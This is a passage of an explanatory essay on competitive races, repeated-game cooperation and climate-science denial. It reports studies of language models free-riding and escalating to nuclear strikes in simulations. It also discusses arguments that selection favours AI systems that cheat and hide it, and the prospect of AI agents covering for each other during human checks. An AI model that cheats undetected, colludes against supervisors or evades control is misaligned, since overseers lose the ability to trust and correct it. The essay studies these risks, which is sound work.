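In all these models, agents keep the goals they started with. Competition can still change which goals are common, because agents with some goals spread and agents with others disappear. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this idea to AI. He notes that natural selection doesn't require genes, only three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified:

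- Individuals differ from each other.
- Later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Some kinds spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads them at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. He compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must never get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught. If that makes more money for its owners, other companies will copy it.

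Even a small competitive advantage can be enough for AI systems that cheat to displace honest ones. If 1% of systems cheated, and their numbers grew 10% faster per generation than those of honest systems, the two groups would be equal in size after about 48 generations. After another 48, cheats would make up 99% of the population. The population's goals would then be almost completely different, even though no individual system had changed its goals. Ninety-six human generations would take more than 2,000 years, but companies can replace AI systems far more quickly.

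Even if the orthogonality thesis is right, competition will make some goals much more common than others. Intelligence may strengthen this effect, since a more capable system would find more chances to cheat and be better at hiding it. The same process could affect companies if investors and customers favor those that take fewer precautions.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that cheating gives an AI system an advantage. People decide which systems to copy, much as dog breeders decide which dogs to breed, and breeders have produced animals gentler than wolves. If customers could tell which systems cheated and stopped buying them, honest systems would spread faster. Hendrycks answers that a system may need only to appear useful, and that AI systems may eventually take over the job of choosing and designing their successors. His argument is therefore strongest for faults that buyers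 can't see or don't mind. He also accepts that worldwide cooperation could end the competition that drives the selection, though he thinks such cooperation would have to be unprecedented. The 10% above is an invented figure, and nobody knows how large the advantage of cheating would be.

### Ways out of a race

Real rivals can make agreements, check on each other, face lawsuits and share what they win. Simple race models leave most of this out, and critics think this omission makes races look harder to escape than they are.

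An agreement may be enough in an assurance game, where each side wants to keep it as long as it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides want to break the agreement, so it needs a penalty for breaking it. Agreements are therefore easier when the parties believe the danger is large. But if an agreement needs everyone's consent, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

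Hendrycks and colleagues think the best agreements would include strong verification and enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh show why verification has to be quick. AI companies often work on systems for months before releasing them, and rivals can't see those systems in the meantime. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races in secret for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if rivals can detect racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to report on unreleased systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, so such checks may be hardest to introduce once a race has begun.

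This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals can be dangerous, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to one another. A team can use the information only to judge how much risk it must take to win. When firms can react, a firm has less reason to cheat on an agreement to slow down if it expects its rival to notice and speed up. Publishing capabilities could therefore help to keep such an agreement going, but could make a race worse without one.

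Penalties can also discourage racing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that people find out a developer was careless and refuse to use its products, leaving it with nothing. In the two-developer game with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a one-in-three chance of this penalty would remove the incentive to race against a rival who holds. A developer whose rival raced would still have no incentive to hold, unless the penalty was worse than losing the race.

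Legal liability could supply a harsher penalty, but no court could punish a company after human extinction. Courts would have to punish smaller accidents, or carelessness itself, beforehand, so that developers bear more of the risk they create. *To regulate or not* (2019) also models an AI race, and its basic version puts the whole risk on the developers who ignore safety. If a catastrophe in the two-developer game spared anyone who held, holding against a racer would give 0 instead of −*p*, and racing would be the best reply only if *p* was below one third. Real extinction would spare no one, so a developer who holds back alone gains little protection.

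Rivals could also agree in advance that the winner will share its gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines this idea by building on Armstrong and colleagues' model. Sharing lowers enmity because a rival's success becomes less of a loss. In the two-developer game with a 10% risk, a promise to give the loser a third of the prize would remove the temptation to race when the rival holds back. If the winner gave away half, a developer would also gain nothing by racing when the rival races. Such a promise would be hard to make binding. A company could put shares in a trust before the race ended, but it could not do the same with military or political power, and a winner with enough of either could refuse to share.

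## Do more intelligent people and machines cooperate more?

Most real rivals, such as companies that release a new AI model every few months, meet repeatedly, so they can reward or punish each other in ways that rivals who meet only once can't. This can make cooperation worthwhile, and in experiments more intelligent people have been better at taking advantage of it. AI models that reason before they answer have often cooperated less than models that don't, though the size of the difference varies greatly.

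### Why it matters whether there is a next round

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability *δ* that they will play another. Each gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets *T*. Both threaten permanent retaliation, so after a single defection neither will ever cooperate again. A player who keeps cooperating can expect:

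*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *δ*)

A player who defects gets *T* once and then *P* in every later round:

*T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when:

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. With a 75% chance of another round, a player who cooperates can expect 12 in total and one who defects can expect 8. With a 25% chance, cooperating brings 4 and defecting about 5.3. Impatience has the same effect as a lower chance of another round, because an impatient player gives less weight to future rewards.

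This works only if nobody knows which round will be the last. If both players know there will be exactly ten rounds, both will defect in the tenth, because no round follows in which they could be punished. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start.

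Greater intelligence may reduce cooperation in games like the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the winnings grow. Theory predicts that the first player will end it at once. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) mentions a study in which people who were better at reasoning backwards from the end of the game made choices closer to that prediction.

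### Smarter groups in repeated games

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. The result held up in several checks. But universities with high scores differ in other ways, such as wealth, so the comparison can't show that intelligence caused the cooperation.

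Proto and his co-authors measured intelligence directly in experiments with 792 people, most of whom had never taken a course in game theory. The participants took a reasoning test, and two days later the researchers put high and low scorers into separate sessions without telling them why. Each person then spent 45 minutes playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game. After every round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12.

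High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, high scorers were cooperating in 80% to 90% of rounds and low scorers in about 40%.

The gap grew out of small lapses. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect, although this was a poor move under every strategy the researchers identified. They compare these lapses to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but still fail to follow it. The lapses add up over repeated rounds, so if each player had a hypothetical 2% chance of lapsing in any round, a pair would keep cooperating through the next three rounds about 89% of the time. If the chance were 10%, they would do so only about 53% of the time.

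Low scorers were also slower to learn which strategies earned more. In their last five games, about 44% of them were still defecting in every round, although cooperating with players who cooperated would have earned 28% more. High scorers played faster and so got more practice, but Proto and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared players after the same number of rounds.

In mixed sessions, cooperation rose among both high and low scorers. Players with the same test score earned about three units less per round in low-scoring sessions than in mixed ones, so their results depended on other people's intelligence as well as their own. The researchers suggest that the smarter players may have taught the others, partly by reliably punishing defection.

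### Skill or kindness?

Intelligence could just as easily have helped people cheat. Collins, in *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, quotes two writers who suspect that intelligence is more useful for defecting than for cooperating, because defection takes "trickery and deception". That may be true of a single encounter, but when people deal with each other repeatedly, the victims can retaliate.

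The evidence suggests that the high scorers were more skilful rather than kinder. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, high and low scorers both cooperated rarely, apart from one unusual session. High scorers were no more likely than low scorers to say that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, raised cooperation by about ten percentage points at the start, but the difference was small by the end.

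The threshold alone can't explain the drop at 50%. With these payoffs the threshold is 2/25, or 0.08, so the threat of retaliation could have sustained cooperation at either 50% or 75%. But a player also has to trust a new partner, because cooperating with a persistent defector means losing 13 units in the first round. These payoffs imply that, with a 75% chance of another round, a player does better to start by cooperating if there is at least a 16% chance that the partner will also start by cooperating and continue to do so. With a 50% chance of another round, that minimum rises to 38%.

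People with high and low intelligence scores did equally well in a repeated stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so. This is mildly encouraging, because if a danger is frightening enough to give competitors in a race the same incentives, they would not need exceptional intelligence to cooperate. However, the laboratory players could try again after a failure, which may not be possible in a race that risks extinction.

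More intelligent people can also be more generous when a game is played only once. In an experiment with trainee truck drivers, the first player could send money to a second, who was free to keep it all. Trainees with higher IQs sent more, although Jones points out that one might expect less intelligent people to be more trusting. As second players, the higher-IQ trainees returned more to people who had sent a lot and less to people who had sent little. They may have been kinder, or they may have judged correctly that many people return a favour.

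The high scorers in these experiments mostly didn't know how intelligent their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because smarter players put less trust in partners who scored lower. In another game, where the two players preferred different outcomes, the smarter ones tried to force their own preference. People and machines might therefore cooperate less if a few become much more capable than the rest than if all of them improve.

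### Models that reason before they answer

*Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a forum post about Jones's result, cautions that the result covers only humans and has no implications for AI systems without human motives. Researchers have since tested language models on cooperation games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

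In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each of four players has 100 points to keep or contribute. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. But each 100-point contribution returns only 50 points to its contributor, so a player always finishes a single round with more points by keeping them. In their prisoner's dilemma, the partner receives twice the points that a player gives away. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times with every model.

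| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

In every pair, the reasoning model cooperated less than the non-reasoning one, but who developed the model often mattered more than whether it reasoned. Claude with extended thinking cooperated far more than DeepSeek V3 did without it. The best comparisons use the same model with and without reasoning. Claude's cooperation fell by four to six percentage points when it reasoned. GPT-4o's contributions fell from 96% to 33% when Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first.

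GPT-4o and o1 also played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less as the rounds went on. So reasoning helped a model earn more than the others in its group, but groups earned less the more reasoning models they had.

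Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. Contributions to a group grew by 60% and were then split equally among its members. Only one group let its members reward and punish each other, by spending one token to take three from a free-rider or to give one to a contributor.

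Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3. People used punishment more than reward, but every model used reward more. When o1-mini free-rode, its output sometimes included the argument that nothing in its group enforced cooperation and that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

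However, the average contribution of o3-mini, another reasoning model, rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence against a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. The copies at the highest setting earned the least of all the models, even though they contributed more than the other reasoning models.

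### How far the prompts and payoffs mattered

Defecting is the textbook answer in a one-off game scored in points. A model that defects after reasoning may be treating the game as a puzzle to solve, so its choice is weak evidence of how selfish it would be elsewhere. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, the last of GPT-4o's five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", though the prompt had not asked it to be selfish.

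The prompts also left out the chance of another round, which determines whether cooperation is worthwhile. They described "future interaction" as uncertain, even in the repeated games, where the models were not told in advance that there would be more rounds. Li and Shirado did this on purpose, because the models' training data may include advice that cooperation works well in repeated games, which the models could simply repeat. But without the chance of another round, the models could not do the calculation that Proto's participants could. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, *T* is 300, *R* is 200 and *P* is 100, so the threshold is 0.5. A model can't work out whether cooperating is worthwhile if it isn't told whether the chance of another round is 10% or 90%.

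This explains the one-off results better than the repeated ones. After a few rounds it was clear that the game was continuing, yet the o1 groups still contributed only about a fifth of the time. Payoffs also mattered, since o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points.

Guzman Piedrahita's team gave the models no goal and changed their labels in every round, so no copy could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular partner. Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected when the team varied the payoffs or presented the game as a story, so it is less likely that one odd prompt caused the difference between them. But all the models in both experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

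People may show a similar pattern. The 2012 study whose title Li and Shirado borrowed found that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more, though researchers still debate why. But thinking for longer is different from being more intelligent. In Proto's repeated games, people who scored high on the intelligence test took less time to cooperate than to defect. Once they had learned that cooperating earned them more, they no longer needed to think about it.

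### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated higher stakes than the games above. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no stated deadline, and the other twelve ended at a known time.

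GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when there was a deadline. It was so restrained without one that it lost all four of its games against the other models, but it won six out of eight with one. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median score of GPT-5.2's most extreme action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear strike, although Gemini had predicted more restraint. The simulation sometimes made an action more extreme by accident, and it turned this strike into all-out war.

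The theory of repeated games predicts this, since nobody can retaliate after the last turn. But the deadlines came with different stories about what was at stake, which may explain part of the change. Some stories also pushed the models towards aggression, such as one in which a rising power's opportunity might not come again. Payne did not compare stronger and weaker versions of the same model, so his results can't show whether greater capability makes escalation more likely.

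Payne's games do show that a model can reason fluently about danger and still not hold back. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened an all-out nuclear strike. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. By Payne's count, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a model took nuclear action, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

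Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier run a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that produced nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models went on cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. The models often discussed how long the game was likely to last, which is the right thing to consider, but they still behaved very differently. The ability to reason about future rounds therefore doesn't determine what a model will do.

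### When the last round is extinction

Nobody can retaliate after human extinction. A developer or government considering a step that might cause extinction can still fear the catastrophe itself, but it has no reason to fear a rival's response afterwards. Experiments in which people learn to cooperate over dozens of games are therefore of little use in predicting whether it would take that step. Players who trusted the wrong partner in those games lost a few units and then started a new game.

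However, most of the steps that lead to such a catastrophe happen repeatedly. AI companies release one model after another, and states negotiate over weapons for decades. A company that hides a dangerous test result this year can lose access to its rivals' results next year. Smarter leaders might sustain such cooperation for longer, as the high scorers did, provided they can tell when a rival has cheated.

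Restraint may fail when people start to think that the race will end soon. Suppose two AI developers have payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, as in the first example, and each expects a 90% chance that the race will still be open next year. That is well above the threshold of 50%, so the threat of retaliation can keep them both careful. A few years later, they believe there is a 60% chance that the next system will settle the race for good. That leaves a 40% chance of another round, which is too low for the threat to work. If they could foresee this a year ahead, each would already have less reason to hold back, so better foresight could make restraint fail sooner.

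Rivals can sometimes avoid this problem by dividing a dangerous step into smaller ones. Two countries that want to scrap 1,000 warheads each could do it 50 at a time and inspect each other's work after every batch. If one cheated, the other would be only 50 warheads behind and could stop. Switching on a machine that might escape human control can't be divided this way, so any agreement would have to stop the developers before they switched it on.

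The players' cooperation might also harm everyone else. Two companies that agree to keep quiet about their accidents are cooperating, and so are AI agents that cover for each other when human supervisors check on them. In either case, more skilful cooperation would make a catastrophe harder to prevent.

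## Do people reject climate science because they lack knowledge or because of their motives?

Rivals are unlikely to act together against a danger if some of them don't believe in it. Researchers have studied such disbelief most closely for climate change, which could do enormous damage even if it never threatened human survival. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that human activity caused the recent warming. But *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 20% of American adults said that humans play little or no part in climate change, and another 30% said only a partial role.

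The cognitive hypothesis is that people reject climate science because they don't know the evidence or can't follow it. The motivational hypothesis is that they reject it because accepting it would mean losing something they value, such as their friends' approval or a clear conscience about flying.

If the cognitive hypothesis is right, people who know a lot of science and are good with numbers should be closer to the scientists' view, and liberals and conservatives among them should disagree less. If the motivational hypothesis is right, ability won't close the gap between liberals and conservatives and may widen it, because able people are better at finding arguments for what their group already believes. Both hypotheses could be partly right. *The political psychology of climate denial* (2026) attributes denial to a mixture of causes, including social identity, confirmation bias and the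 feeling that the danger is far away.

### Knowledge and polarisation

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested these predictions on 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10. The participants also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one problem, they had to work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The correct answer is five cents, but many people say ten because that answer comes to mind first.

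People who scored higher on science knowledge and numeracy were slightly less worried about climate change (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). Participants' values mattered far more. Those who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective action rated it at 7.4. As scores rose, concern fell among the hierarchical participants (a correlation of −0.12) and rose slightly among the egalitarian ones (0.08), so the two groups disagreed most among the highest scorers. The same happened with nuclear power. Pew Research Center (2016) also found that party and ideology strongly predicted Americans' answers to some 25 questions about climate change and climate scientists, even after accounting for education.

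Kahan and colleagues think each person may be acting sensibly. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends, but his opinion has almost no effect on the climate. Suppose he has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the right climate policy would be worth $50,000 to him. Voting on an accurate belief is then worth half a cent to him, much less than getting on with his workmates. But if everybody thinks this way, the country may fail to act, and everybody loses. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, and greater intelligence could make it worse by helping people fit in with their own side.

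The survey is weak evidence for this explanation. A correlation of −0.12 means that test scores account for only about 1.4% of the variation in concern among the hierarchical participants. The survey also tested knowledge of subjects such as electrons, which is different from knowledge of greenhouse gases. The results do count against the idea that better general science education would by itself make people agree about the climate. But they don't show that able people use their ability to defend their group, and Kahan and colleagues called for experiments to test this.

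In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) looked at six issues in the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Liberals and conservatives who scored higher on a science test disagreed more about climate change, human evolution and stem cell research, but not about genetically modified food or nanotechnology. The motivational hypothesis predicts this difference, because views on the last two topics have not become a sign of political loyalty. However, the climate results come from only 141 people, and among them the gap did not grow significantly with general education.

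Drummond and Fischhoff also suggest that overconfidence could explain the pattern. Earlier studies found that people who merely think they know a lot of science are more polarised too. Educated people may be more certain of whatever they believe.

A gap can also widen while both sides move closer to the evidence. *Understanding factual belief polarization* notes that highly educated people reject the scientific consensus on climate change less often than others do, although political ideology is the strongest predictor of their views. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives accept the consensus among people with little education, and 90% and 50% do among the highly educated. The gap doubles from 20 points to 40, even though the educated people on both sides are better informed. But this can't explain the results for hierarchical participants in Kahan's survey, whose concern fell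 as their scores rose.

### Reading a table of numbers

A survey can't show why able people disagree, but an experiment can give everybody the same evidence and see what they make of it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults a table of made-up results and asked them what it showed. Some saw results for a skin cream, and others saw results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these numbers:

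| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The proportions in the last column, which participants had to work out for themselves, support the conclusion that gun control reduces crime. The obvious mistake is to compare 223 with 107 or 75 and conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same proportions supported the conclusion that gun control increases crime.

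Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. When it was about skin cream, three quarters of the most numerate tenth got it right, and politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about guns, only 57% of that group got it right, and highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it suited their politics than if it didn't. For people with low numeracy, the difference was 25 points.

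Kahan and colleagues think numerate people check their first impression mainly when they dislike it. Suppose a numerate conservative glances at the table and thinks it shows that gun control works. He looks again and finds his mistake. If his first glance suggests that gun control fails, he stops there. A less numerate conservative may want to find the mistake just as much but not know how. Psychologists call this motivated numeracy.

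The growth of the gap from 25 to 45 points distinguishes motivated numeracy from ordinary bias, but the estimate of that growth is very imprecise. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true growth could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Only about 110 people scored in the top tenth for numeracy, and the experiment divided them among four versions of the table.

Most later studies have not confirmed motivated numeracy. Nurse and Grant (2019), in *I’ll See It When I Believe It*, tested it on climate change in Australia. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count that study as the one successful independent replication, against six failures and three mixed results. One of the mixed results is a 2021 replication in which the economist Emil Persson and co-authors preregistered their method of analysis.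 One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found that Democrats and Republicans did about equally well at reading tables on masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

Stagnaro and colleagues then ran their own preregistered test with 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original study. They used the original numbers and five political topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. Participants were biased: they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped people just as much when the correct answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

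The newer test deserves more weight because it was larger and preregistered, and because the original result was so imprecise. The newer test did not cover climate change, so Nurse and Grant's finding may still hold for that topic.

Earlier research by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West also suggests that a bias can be about equally strong at every level of ability. In a study reported in 2008, they asked some American students whether the United States should ban a dangerous German car, and others whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous American one. The students were more willing to ban the German car, and those with high SAT scores favoured their own country about as much as the rest. Higher scorers did avoid some other errors, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Greater intelligence may therefore help people read evidence about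 a danger correctly without making them any fairer to the other side.

### Disagreement without a motive

Even a clear political difference in how people respond to evidence may have nothing to do with what they want to believe. In a 2019 review of the research on climate change, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath explained that people who are all trying to be accurate can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they trust different sources. A researcher who sees only their conclusions can't tell whether trust or motivated reasoning produced them, which is called an identification problem.

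Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief, makes the problem easier to see. Let *H* be the claim that humans are the main cause of global warming, and let *E* be a report that someone publishes about it. After reading the report, a person should believe *H* with probability:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) *P*(*H*) / [*P*(*E* | *H*) *P*(*H*) + *P*(*E* | not *H*) *P*(not *H*)]

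Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50%, and both want only to know the truth. A panel of climate scientists then reports that humans are the main cause. Ann thinks there was a 90% chance that the panel would say this if it were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. Her new probability is:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

Ben has heard that scientists get more funding when their results are alarming. He thinks there was a 90% chance that the panel would say this if it were true, and an 80% chance even if it were false. His new probability is:

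(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

Next, a think tank reports that humans are not the main cause. Ann expects the think tank to say this whatever the truth is, so she stays at 90%. Ben trusts the think tank. He thinks it had a 20% chance of reporting this if humans were the main cause and an 80% chance if they weren't, so he drops to 22%. Ann and Ben are now 68 percentage points apart, even though they have read the same two reports.

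If they were worse at weighing evidence and moved only half as far from 50%, Ann would be at 70% and Ben at 36%, just 34 points apart. So polarisation can grow with ability, as it did in Kahan's survey, even if nobody is defending a group. Ben's error comes from ignorance about whom to trust, not from poor reasoning, and lessons about greenhouse gases would not correct it.

Ben's distrust might be motivated. Perhaps he believed the rumour about funding because he likes his truck. One could check whether he would have called the panel unreliable before he knew its conclusion, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because a surprising result is a fair reason to doubt its source. For example, a thermometer that reads 60°C in a bedroom is probably broken.

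In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) studied two British samples of 556 and 1,198 people. They found that people's attitudes to rules for cutting carbon dioxide emissions predicted how they judged made-up data on whether such rules work. They call this motivated reasoning, but someone with good reasons to think a rule useless should also be suspicious of data in its favour.

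The table experiments partly avoid the problem, because participants only have to say what the numbers show, whether or not they trust them. When Stagnaro and colleagues also accounted for participants' existing beliefs about each policy, the political bias was still about 8 points. This is fairly good evidence that motives matter, though a survey may measure earlier beliefs too crudely to fully remove their influence.

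Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tried to separate people's politics from their prior beliefs about climate change. The two don't always go together. In one survey, 53% of conservative Republicans thought that human activity contributes to warming at least to some degree. Bago and colleagues asked Americans how much they agreed with six arguments, three for human-caused climate change and three against. Some participants had unlimited time. Others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time, which makes careful thought difficult.

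Bago and colleagues found that participants who had time to think judged arguments more in line with what they already believed about climate change. If people reason to defend their party, time to think should have driven apart Republicans and Democrats who started with the same beliefs, but they found no sign of this. The participants may have been doing what Ann and Ben did, and Bago and colleagues infer that accurate information could change minds in the long run.

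But a motive could have shaped a person's beliefs years before the experiment. If a man started to doubt climate science at 20 to fit in with his friends and took part in the experiment at 40, the analysis would count his doubt as an earlier belief and not attribute it to a motive.

Few people become more extreme after seeing evidence. In *Contested science*, 11.9% of participants moved further in the direction they already leaned after seeing evidence about climate change, and they came from across the range of opinion. Participants who could best judge whether they had interpreted the evidence correctly were the least likely to do this. That ability is also a cognitive skill, and it may reduce polarisation more than numeracy does.

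### Giving people a motive at random

If researchers randomly choose who gets a motive, trust and earlier beliefs should be the same on average in people with and without it. Stoetzer and Zimmermann did this in 2023 with 4,000 American adults. Some participants could keep $20 that would otherwise go to a climate charity, and those who kept it had a reason to hope that the science was weak. Others could only divide the $20 between two climate charities. Participants then guessed how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, and they could earn up to $4 for accuracy.

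Over 40% of those who could keep the money did so, but having the choice did not make people more sceptical on average. Participants who could keep the money guessed that 33.3 scientists in 100 had doubts, compared with 35.6 among those who couldn't, a small difference that is the opposite of the hypothesised effect. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 0.8 scientists in 100.

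Other participants faced the same choices about money and then chose between a video that followed the science and one that played climate change down. About half chose the slanted video, whether or not they had been able to keep the $20. When Stoetzer and Zimmermann told people about the videos before they decided about the money, giving them a ready excuse to keep it, the share who kept it did not rise significantly.

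This is good evidence that a small selfish gain doesn't turn people into climate sceptics, but much weaker evidence about large gains. Only one participant in ten had a chance of being paid, and $20 is trivial compared with a career in the oil industry. The people who gave up the money may also have become less sceptical, since making a sacrifice gives people a reason to take the cause seriously. The median guess was 5 scientists lower among people who had the chance to keep the money, which is slight evidence of such a shift.

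The experiment tested self-interest, while Kahan's explanation is about group loyalty. Loyalty is harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign people to political parties. Stoetzer and Zimmermann say that loyalty could still be the main cause of climate denial. They also suggest that people may not see harming the climate as wrong, and so need no excuse for it.

The size of the guesses supports a modest version of the cognitive hypothesis. Participants thought that about a third of climate scientists doubt the human cause of global warming, when hardly any do, even though they could earn money for accuracy. Republicans guessed 13 points higher than Democrats, so politics mattered, but the average was far too high even among people who had no chance to keep the $20. People can correct this mistake without understanding climate physics, but only if they believe whoever tells them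 about the consensus, and someone like Ben might not.

### Companies that paid for doubt

Some distrust of climate scientists came from campaigns that oil companies paid for. An oil company could lose billions if governments restrict emissions, and it can profit from other people's doubts without sharing them. An ordinary voter, by contrast, gains little from doubting climate science except the approval of friends.

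Some of the best recent evidence comes from a 2023 paper in Science by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, which compared actual warming with the forecasts that ExxonMobil's scientists reported from 1977 to 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists did.

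ExxonMobil gave the public a different impression. Supran and Oreskes had earlier studied 187 of its documents, including advertisements written to look like newspaper opinion pieces. They found that about 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, but 12% of the advertisements did and 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone. It objected that many of the advertisements came from Mobil, which was a separate company until 1999. Supran and Oreskes responded by analyzing each company separately and concluded that both had misled the public.

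Other companies took part in similar campaigns. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

Lack of knowledge does not explain why a company would campaign to cast doubt on climate science when its own scientists had made accurate forecasts. Motivated reasoning may not explain it either, since a company can spread doubts that its managers don't hold, although some executives may have persuaded themselves. It is much harder to say how much public doubt these campaigns caused, because politicians and news outlets were also spreading the same arguments.

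Still, the motives of a few companies can explain some of the public's ignorance. Suppose an oil company paid for the think tank report that Ben read. If he learned this and decided the think tank would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, his probability would return from 22% to 53%. He might also wonder who started the rumour about scientists' funding.

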